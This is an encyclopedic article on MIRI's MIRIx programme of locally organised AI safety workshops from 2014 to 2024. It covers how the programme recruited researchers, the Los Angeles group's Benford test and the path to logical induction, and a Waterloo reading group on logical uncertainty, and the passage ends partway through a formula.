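# MIRIx: the local research workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014–2024

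## What MIRIx was and how it worked

MIRIx was a programme run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI offered to pay the expenses of workshops and reading groups that other people organised on its research problems. It announced the programme in May 2014 and had ended it by May 2024. The research concerned the safety of future AI systems more capable than people, especially the mathematics of how such a system would reason and make decisions. Some groups were a handful of friends reading papers together, while others tried to prove new results. A few participants went on to work for MIRI.

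### MIRI in 2013 and 2014

MIRI had been fully a research institute for little more than a year when it launched the programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It then sold the conference and took its present name in January 2013. That April its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of what it then called Friendly AI, meaning "a stably self-improving AI with humane values".

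MIRI (2013) gave practical reasons for the change. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing their own outreach, and they had more prestige than MIRI. Mathematics also spread more easily than arguments about the future of AI, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views on why it matters. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

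MIRI's new plan was to run small workshops rather than hire straight away, because workshops were a cheap way to find out which problems researchers could make progress on and who was good at them. It held five in 2013. The first lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, only five of whom could stay throughout. The other four workshops lasted a week each. Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that 35 researchers had attended, 15 of them with doctorates and only three with a faculty post at assistant professor level or above. MIRI received 227 serious applications in about six months, far more than it had places for. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop.

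Muehlhauser thought the workshops had succeeded in finding people to hire and in producing results. But the researchers who first encountered MIRI's problems there later did less independent work on them than he had hoped. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

By June 2014, MIRI had also recognized that newcomers found it hard to contribute at its workshops, because they first needed better tutorials and more time with the problems (*Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, 2014). It decided to fill its research workshops mostly or entirely with people who had followed the work for a long time, and it held only one in 2014. This was probably sensible for the research, but it left newcomers with fewer ways in when MIRI believed it was the only place offering full-time jobs of this kind. The same plan listed MIRIx among the ways to find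 new people. MIRI did not explicitly link MIRIx to the difficulty newcomers faced, but a local group that met repeatedly could give beginners the hours of preparation that a one-week workshop could not.

### The problems the groups were to work on

In late 2014 MIRI set out its research agenda, agent foundations, which covered mathematical and philosophical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals reliably. The central difficulty, according to MIRI (2018), is that nobody knows how to characterise good reasoning and decision-making "for agents embedded in their environment".

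Traffic is an everyday example. A driver sees on a phone that a side road is clear and considers taking it, but thousands of other drivers are looking at the same map and reasoning the same way, so the road will soon be full. The driver's own reasoning is part of what the driver has to predict. The textbook picture of a decision doesn't fit this case, because it assumes someone who stands outside the situation, lists the options and works out the result of each. The problem can occur in a purer form in software, because one program may be able to read another's source code or may interact with an exact copy of itself. Andrew Critch, who joined MIRI in 2015, studied such programs in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. He proved that a wide range of programs with limited computing resources can cooperate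 in a single round without being open to exploitation, if they can read each other's code.

The agenda had three parts. The first and most developed was reliable reasoning and decision-making. The second, error tolerance, concerned systems that remain safe and open to correction when their designers have made mistakes. The third was specifying what a system should value.

Logical uncertainty belongs to the first part. It is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what one already knows but has not been worked out. For example, a shopper who can see the price of every item in a trolley has all the information needed to find the total, but may still have to guess whether they have enough cash. Standard probability theory does not allow for this guess, because it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows from what the reasoner already believes. No real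 person or computer can work out all of those consequences.

What would a good guess look like? MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) gives two conditions that it ought to meet. The first is that probabilities should respect the logical relations one knows about. If a calculation can output only one number, then "it outputs 3" and "it outputs 7" exclude each other, so the two probabilities must add up to at most 1, even for someone with no time to run the calculation:

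$$P(\text{output is }3) + P(\text{output is }7) \le 1$$

The second condition is that probabilities should follow observed regularities. Someone who has looked at enough digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even without a proof. By early 2016, MIRI's researchers had a separate algorithm for each condition, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant then found a way to meet both conditions at once, a theory called logical induction. MIRI described it in *2016 in review* (2017) as possibly its most significant technical result to date.

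Questions like these suited amateurs with mathematical training, who could start with paper, a whiteboard and some logic and didn't need a laboratory or a large computer.

### How the programme got its name

Garrabrant was also there at the beginning of MIRIx. He and a few others in Los Angeles wanted to hold events like MIRI's workshops without waiting for MIRI to organise them, and they called theirs "mini" MIRI workshops, or something close to that. MIRI asked them to choose another name, since this one implied that MIRI was in charge, and suggested "MIRIx".

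The name was modelled on TEDx, which the conference organisation TED lets local organisers use, under a free licence, for events they plan themselves. When Marius Adrian Nicoara asked on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, whether a MIRIx chapter was similar to a TEDx event, one of the people who had started the Los Angeles workshops with Garrabrant confirmed the analogy and told the story above. This account is one participant's recollection, and it is vague about the original name. If it is right, people outside MIRI were planning or holding workshops before the programme had a name, and MIRI added the name, the money and an invitation to everyone else to do the same.

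### The offer of May 2014

On 29 May 2014 MIRI published the invitation on its blog under a title that said it wanted to fund "your independently-organized Friendly AI workshop". MIRI addressed it to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers, who work with logic and probability. MIRI did not ask for a degree, a university post or previous research in the blog post or on the programme's own page.

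An organiser began by filling in an application form. On the programme page, MIRI promised to work out the details with each applicant and send advice on running the event. In some cases, one of its full-time research fellows would also attend the group's first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions. MIRI offered this only for the first meeting and did not guarantee it. It had three full-time research fellows that summer.

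Organisers could choose almost any format for a workshop. They could gather some friends, as MIRI suggested, to read its papers, "eat some snacks, scribble some ideas on whiteboards", and go out to dinner, or they could hold a research workshop of several days to pursue one line of attack on one problem. MIRI set no minimum attendance in either text and asked for no paper or report afterwards. This made a group easy to start, but it also meant that a group could meet for years and leave hardly any trace, which is one reason so little is known about most of them.

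MIRI reimbursed organisers for their expenses, and MIRI (2019) described the programme as helping to cover "basic expenses". The amount it spent is unclear. Its original offer stated no spending limit and did not list eligible costs, and the annual reviews that counted groups and events did not give the programme's cost. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014, and it had expected its own workshops in 2013, with four to eight participants, to cost about $5,000 each. An evening of snacks and whiteboards must have cost a small fraction of that $5,000, though a multi-day event with travel might have come closer.

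### A path to a job

MIRI said it funded MIRIx workshops to get more people to learn and think about AI safety problems, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire.

These are nearly the same goals Muehlhauser set for MIRI's own workshops in 2013, except that the MIRIx list replaces concrete progress on open problems with invitations to MIRI's workshops. MIRI would have welcomed a theorem from a local group, and its description of the multi-day workshop leaves room for one, but it justified the spending by the people it expected to find.

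The three purposes work as stages of selection. A student comes to a local meeting out of curiosity and learns what the problems are. If the student keeps coming and has good ideas, MIRI hears of it and invites them to one of its own workshops, where its researchers can work with them for a week. MIRI then chooses whom to hire from those workshops. In its review of 2014, written by Muehlhauser the following spring, MIRI called MIRIx "a key component of our prospecting and development pipeline" and described its recruiting as a funnel from finding prospects, through developing them, to hiring.

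By then MIRI had begun to use the later stages, inviting people who showed promise in MIRIx groups, along with the best direct applicants, to a series of workshops in summer 2015. It was also starting to pay "particularly productive" participants for part-time remote research on its agenda, a step between volunteering and employment that it had not mentioned in its original offer. In July, with four of the six summer workshops finished, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) said they were meant to ease a "talent bottleneck". The workshops led directly to two job offers, one to Mihály Bárász and one to Garrabrant, who joined the staff that December.

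Garrabrant went through nearly every stage. He helped start a local group, visited MIRI as a researcher in 2014, worked for it remotely as a paid associate, attended the 2015 workshops and was hired. But it is hard to judge the programme by his case, because he was organising workshops before MIRIx had its name and might well have reached MIRI without it.

### How many people took part

MIRI's fullest count, in its review of 2014, was about 85 people who had attended at least one MIRIx workshop and 14 active groups around the world. That is roughly six people per group, if few people attended more than one group. It is also well over twice the number of researchers who had attended MIRI's own workshops in 2013. MIRI had also contracted one participant, James Cook, to look after MIRIx and help it grow. Muehlhauser had been disappointed by the growth of the research programme as a whole in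 2014, which he blamed mostly on a lack of staff to launch recruiting projects, and Cook's contract was one of the remedies.

All these figures are MIRI's own, and they measure attendance, so someone who came once counts the same as someone who spent the year on a proof. The programme should also not get credit for MIRI's growth from one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 to four, which MIRI reported in the same review. The three new researchers were Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Patrick LaVictoire. Fallenstein and Soares joined in April 2014, before the programme was announced, and LaVictoire's work had already been a focus of MIRI's workshops in 2013.

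MIRI later counted events instead of groups. It sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015 and supported "dozens" in 2016, but it did not report in either year's review how many groups held them or how many people came, so the figures cannot show whether the programme was growing. If there were still about 14 groups in 2015, the average group held between two and three sponsored events that year. Some may have met more often without claiming money from MIRI.

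MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the institute was then changing its recruitment to reach more people with engineering backgrounds. According to its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019 for new lines of research, which needed skills it found much easier to hire for. MIRIx remained part of the older, slower route into agent foundations research. MIRI was still hiring for that work in 2018, generally from among people it already knew, and it advised anyone interested to start by talking to researchers online or at a local MIRIx group.

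## The Los Angeles group and the Benford test

The Los Angeles group is the best documented MIRIx group, mainly because Garrabrant later published a dated account of his research, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. In December 2013 he described an idea for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements to Abram Demski, whom he knew from a local meetup for readers of LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI. Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem and had published his own proposal in 2012, but Garrabrant had thought of him as "just a smart person". Demski told him that the new idea was either wrong or equivalent to the 2012 proposal, and Garrabrant came to agree that Demski's version was better.

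Garrabrant's idea was to find a set of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but did not, shift the probabilities to correct the total, and repeat. The two tried to prove that this procedure would settle on a definite answer. They gave up some time before August 2014, when they realised that learning "A implies B" could make the probability of B fall sharply. Whenever B is true, "A implies B" is also true, so learning the implication should never lower B's probability. If B starts at 0.3 and the implication at 0.6, for example, learning the implication should raise B's probability to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

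### The first meetings

While they were still working on the proposal, the pair started a group. In *Southern California FAI Workshop*, Garrabrant (2014) invited anyone interested in Friendly AI to spend 26 April at an institute of the University of Southern California. He suggested reading one or two of MIRI's papers first, and said experience in mathematics was probably necessary but experience in AI was not. He dropped his original title, "Mini-MIRI Workshop", after a reader objected. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI himself, though Demski had attended one of its workshops. MIRI paid for the food, a month before it publicly announced MIRIx.

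Nine people worked from ten in the morning until five, according to *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*. They spent much of the day on how to repair a set of probabilities that contradict one another. They proposed treating the probabilities as the coordinates of a point and moving to the nearest point on the flat surface where the consistent sets lie. Garrabrant soon found that this fails even in three dimensions. If exactly one of three statements is true, their probabilities must add up to 1. The method would change probabilities of 1, 1 and 0 to 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and a probability cannot be negative.

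One attendee remembered the day differently, saying that two other topics got equal time and that the hosts kept discussing the probability problem for seven hours after the workshop officially ended. The attendee, who knew little mathematics, enjoyed the day but found the intensity of the others "a little bit frightening".

The group planned to meet every month. It was using the MIRIx name by its second meeting, on 14 June. The notice for that meeting, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, proposed focusing on how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Garrabrant's history does not record how often the group met after that or who came.

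### A digit nobody can compute

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had written a MIRI report on the subject. At some point they talked about assigning a probability of 1/10 to a very late digit of π being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant turned this idea into a project for the Los Angeles group and called it the Benford test.

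The test concerns the first digit of a number written 3↑ⁿ3. The arrows stand for a way of building very large numbers, with these rules:

$$3\uparrow^1 k = 3^k,\qquad 3\uparrow^n 1 = 3,\qquad 3\uparrow^n k = 3\uparrow^{n-1}\bigl(3\uparrow^n (k-1)\bigr)$$

When n is 1, the number is 3³, or 27. When n is 2, it is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. When n is 3, it is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) says it is unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of that number.

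A sensible guess is still possible. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. 3ᵏ begins with 1 exactly when the decimal part of k × log₁₀(3) is less than log₁₀(2), which is about 0.301. As k increases, these decimal parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall below 0.301. Of the first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six begin with 1. Every number in the test is a power of 3, so someone who knows this but cannot compute the number should say that it begins with 1 with probability 0.301, even though its first digit is already fixed.

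To turn this into a test for a program, Garrabrant and his co-authors numbered all the sentences in the language of set theory and called the Nth one φ_N. The program receives N and has a limited time to output a probability that φ_N is true. It passes the Benford test if the probabilities it gives for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approach log₁₀(2) as n increases.

The test needs an endless sequence of sentences because a single sentence would be too easy. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually settle any sentence that can be proved or disproved, and can then answer 1 or 0 without guessing. Garrabrant's solution, in a passage that MIRI's *New paper* quotes, was to ask harder and harder questions as the program gets more time.

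A programmer could pass the test by writing the number 0.30103 into the program, but the programmer would then have done all the reasoning, and the program would be no better at guessing digits of π. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore also defined a generalised Benford test. To pass it, a program must find the right probability for every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin, whatever the bias. There are infinitely many such sequences, so nobody can write in all the answers beforehand.

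### When a frequency is a good guess

The next step was to define precisely what it means for a sequence to look like coin tosses. The right overall frequency is not enough, because a sequence can have it and still follow a simple pattern. If true and false sentences strictly alternate, half of them are true, but 0.5 is a poor guess for any one of them because a very short rule predicts them all. Garrabrant's earlier version of the test, in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, contained such an exception. It used Ackermann numbers, another sequence that grows extremely fast. Whenever n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is also a power of 10 and therefore begins with 1, so 0.301 is the wrong answer there.

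The paper's solution is the irreducible pattern, a set of sentences that no short, fast program can divide into parts with noticeably different frequencies of truth. More exactly, S is an infinite set of sentence numbers. Set theory must prove or disprove every sentence in S, and some program must be able to recognise the members of S within a time limit T(N). S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c for which every program W and every whole number m from 3 upwards satisfy

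$$|r(m,W)-p| < \frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here W is a program that picks some members of S within the time limit, for instance every second one, and K(W) is the length of W in bits. The term r(m, W) is the proportion of W's first m picks that are provable, so the left side is the gap between that proportion and the claimed probability p. The bound applies as long as W picks at least m sentences.

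The right side allows for chance. In m tosses of a coin, the frequency of heads typically strays from its expected value by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. If the tosses continue forever, the frequency will occasionally stray further, and the slowly growing term √(log log m) allows for this. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will pick an unusual sample by accident. The paper proves that sentences whose truth depended on independent coin tosses would form an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

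Suppose p is 0.301 and c × K(W) is 2. With natural logarithms, the frequency among W's picks must be within 0.247 of p after 100 picks, within 0.030 after 10,000 and within 0.0032 after a million. The alternating sequence fails because, if a program picks every second sentence, the frequency among its picks stays 0.5 away from the sequence's overall frequency.

Nobody has proved that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, a shorter conference version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wrote that the first digits of these numbers probably follow Benford's law, and that any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys the law would work as well.

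### Six months of failures and an algorithm

The group thought about the test for about six months and repeatedly failed to find anything that passed. Garrabrant described one failed attempt in a later post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The method sampled programs at random, favouring short ones, until it found one that had answered all the earlier questions correctly, and then used that program's next answer.

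However, this rewards programs for sticking to their old guesses. For example, an early question might be whether two of the huge numbers, one far larger than the other, agree, meaning that both begin with 1 or neither does. The right probability is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58. Later there is time to compute the smaller number, and it does begin with 1. The next question is whether the larger one also begins with 1. A program that guessed "they agree" does best to answer yes, because if that guess was wrong the program will be eliminated anyway. The method therefore answers yes with a probability of about 0.58 instead of 0.30. Garrabrant had no complete proof that the method fails the test. He and Demski worked through the counterexample in the comments, where Demski mentioned that they had already discussed the problem extensively in person.

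In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that works, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". It looks for a good reference class, as an insurer does when pricing a policy. The insurer might start with the accident record of all drivers under 25, but if those with sports cars crash much more often, it needs a narrower class for them. The class should also not be needlessly complicated, or it will fit the past record by accident.

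To judge the sentence φ_N, the algorithm tries each of the guesses 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A short program X represents a possible reference class, and another short program Y represents a subclass that might show the guess to be wrong. Both have to accept N. The algorithm then looks at the earlier sentences that both programs accept and whose truth it has had time to settle. It counts them, which gives Q, and finds the proportion that are true, F. The penalty for a guess P is

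$$B=\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right)$$

The first term penalises a complicated reference class, and the second penalises a guess that is further from the record than chance would explain. For each guess and each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest penalty. It scores each guess by the highest of these penalties over all Y, and outputs the guess with the lowest score.

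An invented example has only two programs. One is 10 bits long and accepts every sentence in a sequence, and the other is 14 bits long and accepts only the even-numbered ones. The algorithm has already determined whether each of 20 million earlier sentences is true. It found that 70% of the even-numbered sentences and 30% of the odd-numbered ones were true, so half were true overall. What should it guess for a new even-numbered sentence?

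A guess of 0.5 has a penalty of 10 when Y accepts the whole sequence. When Y accepts only the even-numbered sentences, the penalty is 27.1, because a gap of 0.2 over ten million cases is too large to be luck. The score is the larger penalty, 27.1. A guess of 0.7 has penalties of 14 and 10, so it scores 14, which is better. Every guess between about 0.63 and 0.77 also scores 14, but with a hundred times as many sentences, the tied guesses would all lie within about 0.008 of 0.7.

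The paper's main theorem is that the algorithm passes the generalised Benford test. If S is any irreducible pattern with probability p, the algorithm's answers for the sentences in S converge to p. The proof first shows that a guess very close to p always scores below some fixed ceiling. X can be the program that recognises S, and no Y can then produce a gap larger than the definition allows. The proof then shows that a guess that stays away from p eventually scores above that ceiling, because Y can be the program that recognises S. Whichever short program serves as X, the record stays near p while the number of cases counting against the guess keeps growing.

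The running time is at most proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N). The factor N⁴ arises because the algorithm loops over about N guesses, up to N programs for Y, up to N for X and up to N earlier sentences. For the thousandth sentence this can mean a trillion rounds, each of which involves simulating other programs. Even then, the search covers only programs shorter than about 10 bits, which can express almost nothing. The theorem also guarantees good answers only in the limit, with no bound on when they must become good. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the running time is not practically useful and said they wanted to show that the property was achievable. The Los Angeles group had ruled out work on making such a reasoner fast enough for real use, following MIRI's guidelines on avoiding research that might increase risk.

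### From the group to logical induction

Garrabrant expected writing up the algorithm to be a chore, so he asked Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI to do it, and became a contractor instead. Everything up to this point happened before he was on MIRI's payroll. The group had given him a well-defined problem, a partner in Demski who already knew the subject, and people to try ideas with for six months. The conversation at MIRI about π also helped. Garrabrant's history credits the final algorithm to him rather than to the group.

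The 2015 paper had six authors: Scott Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd of the University of California, Los Angeles; Demski of the University of Southern California; and Joanna Garrabrant and George Koleszarik, who gave no affiliation. Scott Garrabrant and Demski also listed MIRI. The author list does not show who else contributed at the meetings. Some or all of the other four may have attended, but neither the paper nor Scott Garrabrant's history mentions it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, became the seventh author in 2016.

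The paper ended with an open problem. If a sentence has a proof or a disproof, the algorithm's probability for it converges to 1 or 0 as the algorithm meets the same sentence again with more and more double negations in front. If it has neither, the probability might never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues asked whether a program could pass the generalised test and also converge on every sentence to probabilities that are coherent. Coherent probabilities give 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything disprovable, and they satisfy

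$$P(\varphi)=P(\varphi\wedge\psi)+P(\varphi\wedge\neg\psi)$$

In words, the probability of rain must equal the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind. Demski's earlier proposal achieved coherence in the limit but did not learn frequencies in this way. Garrabrant spent most of the next ten months trying to combine the two approaches.

He thought of the solution in February 2016 while walking to work. He noticed that both requirements follow from a single rule about betting, in which each probability is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The rule is that a gambler who starts with limited money, sees the prices each day and chooses when to bet should not be able to win an unlimited amount.

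If a ticket on "the first digit is a 1" costs 25 cents for every number in the Benford test, a gambler who buys every ticket will win a dollar about 30% of the time. That is an average profit of about 5 cents per ticket, and the total grows without limit. A gambler can exploit incoherent prices just as easily. If a sentence and its negation both cost 60 cents, the gambler can sell one ticket of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out only a dollar, since exactly one of the tickets will win.

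Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, pointed out that they could restrict the rule to gamblers whose bets change continuously with the price. Such a gambler cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling, which makes it possible to find prices that leave nothing to exploit. The same day, she and Garrabrant showed that a market could resist every gambler of this kind, and that this was enough for it to pass the Benford test and be coherent in the limit. According to Garrabrant, the main work was then done, and the next six months went mostly into making the theory cleaner.

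Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published the result in *Logical Induction* (2016). In their version, no betting strategy that a computer can work out in reasonable (polynomial) time may earn unlimited profits at limited risk. They cited the Benford paper as an earlier attempt to define the learning of statistical patterns, and called their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". All five authors worked at MIRI, and only Garrabrant had been among the Benford paper's original six authors.

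The theory is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers it to mathematicians as a way for an agent that has not yet found a proof to update its confidence that another agent will cooperate. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel do not discuss logical induction by name, but they argue in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that probabilities one can compute only in the limit, with no known rate of convergence, are "wholly unsatisfying".

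### What outside reviewers thought

A conference on artificial general intelligence accepted the Benford paper in 2016, but the most thorough outside review of MIRI's research that year did not cover it. For that review, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked four technical advisers and eight academics to help assess five of the recent results that MIRI considered its best. Two were papers that continued Garrabrant's work, one on coherence, which he wrote with Demski and others, and one on learning patterns. Another was logical induction, which was still unpublished, and only two people on the advisers' side saw it presented.

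Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for a paper on a different subject. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would do much to reduce the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

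Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, largely accepted the criticism of the two papers. He agreed that neither was particularly compelling on its own, and said MIRI was interested in the difficulty of combining them, which had led to logical induction. Before the reviews, he had predicted a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would think the coherence paper "meh", and a 57% chance for the other. His reply is reasonable about the papers themselves, but it made the value of this line of research depend heavily on a result that hardly anyone outside MIRI had yet seen.

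Logical induction was better received once it was public. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, citing as a major reason a very positive review of the theory by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

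## What the groups in Waterloo, Oxford and other cities did

A MIRIx meeting in Waterloo, Ontario, could be four people reading a paper together. Sam Eisenstat, who studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, organised one on 7 February 2015. He described it that night in *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015), a message to the local LessWrong group's mailing list. He copied in James Cook, who looked after the programme for MIRI.

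Eisenstat had picked three texts on logical uncertainty: one by Fallenstein and one by Demski, both from 2012, and Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, from 2014. The group spent most of its time on Christiano's paper, stopping to discuss whatever was interesting or confusing.

### Updating with incomplete records

Christiano proposed an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and revising them as evidence comes in. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the main difficulty was relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources, without losing the ability to draw useful conclusions.

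The amount of bookkeeping shows why some compromise is necessary. Someone who wants a full record of their beliefs about 30 sentences needs a probability for every combination of true and false, which is more than a billion numbers. If they store only the probability of each sentence and of each pair being true together, they need 465. A post on the Alignment Forum, *a tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, explains the difficulty with this shortcut. After learning A, the reasoner needs a new probability for "B and C", and the usual formula is

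$$P(B\wedge C\mid A)=\frac{P(A\wedge B\wedge C)}{P(A)}$$

The reasoner has never stored the numerator, so Christiano's method looks for a set of beliefs that makes A certain and is otherwise as close as possible to the old set.

How should one measure closeness? The Waterloo group worked through the definition of one kind of measure, a Bregman divergence, and figured out why it made sense to minimise it. To construct one, take a function F whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and draw the straight line that touches the graph at the old belief q. The divergence is the height of the graph above that line at the new belief p:

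$$D_F(p,q)=F(p)-F(q)-F'(q)(p-q)$$

If F(x) is x² and a belief moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the square of the distance moved. Other choices of F give other measures.

A weather forecast gives one argument for the method, though Eisenstat did not write down the group's own reasoning. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.3 to rain with wind, 0.2 to rain without wind and 0.5 to dry weather, and then learns that it is raining. The first two probabilities must now add up to 1. Ordinary probability theory keeps them in the ratio 3 to 2, so they become 0.6 and 0.4. Minimising the squared distance would add 0.25 to each and give 0.55 and 0.45, which is wrong. But if F is x log x, summed over all the possibilities, the closest new beliefs are 0.6 and 0.4. The forum post discusses this version, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It agrees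 with ordinary updating when the reasoner has a full record, and it can still give an answer when the record is incomplete.

The forum post came out of a MIRI workshop in late May 2015, less than four months after the Waterloo meeting, and describes remaining problems with the method. In Christiano's version, the new probability of B after learning A may differ from P(A and B)/P(A), even though the reasoner has stored both numbers. The post proposes a fix, but it can fail after two updates. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/3 and it is almost certain that no two are true together. If the reasoner then learns that two of them are true, the third gets a probability close to −1, because the method keeps the total near 1. The Los Angeles group had run into negative probabilities a year earlier.

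### Dogmatic priors

Eisenstat also explained to the others why certain priors are "dogmatic". A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. He did not define "dogmatic" in his report, but he probably used it as Hutter, Ng and colleagues did in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They call a prior non-dogmatic if every sentence that could be true has a probability above zero. Updating can't change a probability of zero, because it multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence.

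The priors he discussed closely resembled Fallenstein's. Fallenstein started with an enormous but finite list of sentences about arithmetic and considered every way of labelling them true or false. Fallenstein then discarded the labellings that a very long list of proofs contradicts and gave the rest equal probability.

A small example suggests how a prior like this might become dogmatic. Suppose the list contains only a rule, "every number has property X", and its first ten cases. If the rule is true, all ten cases must be true, so only one labelling is possible. If the rule is false, the exception might come after the tenth case, so the ten cases can be labelled in 1,024 ways. The rule therefore has a probability of 1 in 1,025. With thirty cases its probability is about one in a billion, and it approaches zero as the list grows. Checking the first million cases would not help in the limit,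 because infinitely many would remain.

Fallenstein's list also contains a vast number of other sentences, and some of them imply the rule, so this simple count does not settle whether the full prior is dogmatic. Eisenstat conjectured that the full prior is dogmatic.

### What the members needed to learn

The readings covered topics including computability theory, information theory and semidefinite programming, a method of optimisation. Eisenstat thought members should begin with first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, because it "pervades everything being done". He suggested *Computability and Logic*, a textbook that Soares had recommended, though he had read only a few chapters of it himself. He also offered to give lectures.

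The discussion also went beyond the readings. Tobias, one of the four, noticed that part of Christiano's system resembled quantum logic, in which "A and (B or C)" can differ from "(A and B) or (A and C)". He also convinced Eisenstat that type theory, in which a proof can be treated as a kind of computer program, might help with logical uncertainty. Eisenstat watched an introduction to a programming language based on type theory, and liked the idea of proving programs correct but wished it took a quarter to a third as much work.

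Someone who had missed the meeting replied that they would come to the next one. It is unclear whether the group met again.

### Eisenstat's later work

On 4–6 May 2015, Eisenstat attended the first of that year's introductory workshops in Berkeley, to which MIRI invited some MIRIx participants. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists his affiliation as Twitter, so he may already have left Waterloo. Garrabrant and Evan Lloyd, who co-wrote the Benford paper, also attended. Eisenstat came to another MIRI workshop in November 2016, when he was affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, and to a third in March 2017, when he was affiliated with Google.

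MIRI (2017) announced on 31 March that it had hired him as a research fellow. In the announcement, MIRI mentioned his research in mathematical logic at Waterloo, his work at Google on building deep learning models automatically, and three pieces of research he had done with MIRI, but it did not mention MIRIx.

He went from a local group to a workshop to a job in a little over two years, much as MIRI had hoped people would. But in February 2015 he already knew enough to choose the readings and explain parts of them to the others, so the group may have taught its other members more than it taught him.

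At MIRI, Eisenstat kept working on the kind of problem he had discussed in Waterloo. Demski had shown that a reasoner that updates in the standard way on mathematical statements is "trollable", meaning that someone can push its beliefs up and down endlessly by choosing which true statements to reveal next. By early 2018, Eisenstat had answered a question Demski had left open.

For example, suppose that B, X and Y each have probability 0.5 and are independent of one another. Learning that X implies B rules out the case in which X is true and B is false, which raises the probability of B to 2/3. Learning that Y implies not-B brings it back down to 0.5. A speaker with an endless supply of such statements could keep moving the probability up and down forever without lying.

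Eisenstat's solution built on the prior in Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), one of the three Waterloo readings. Demski had pointed out that a general-purpose predictor given true sentences as strings of bits would not treat them as sentences, and so would miss their logical consequences. His prior instead draws sentences at random, one after another, and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears in the sequence.

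Eisenstat proposed treating this sequence as the order in which sentences are proved. The reasoner then updates on the fact that B was, say, the fifth sentence to be proved, rather than on B alone. "Why didn't I think of that?" Demski wrote in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. If μ(B) is the chance of picking B in a single draw, before any rejections, then as long as B is undecided

$$\mu(B)\le P(B)\le 1-\mu(\neg B)$$

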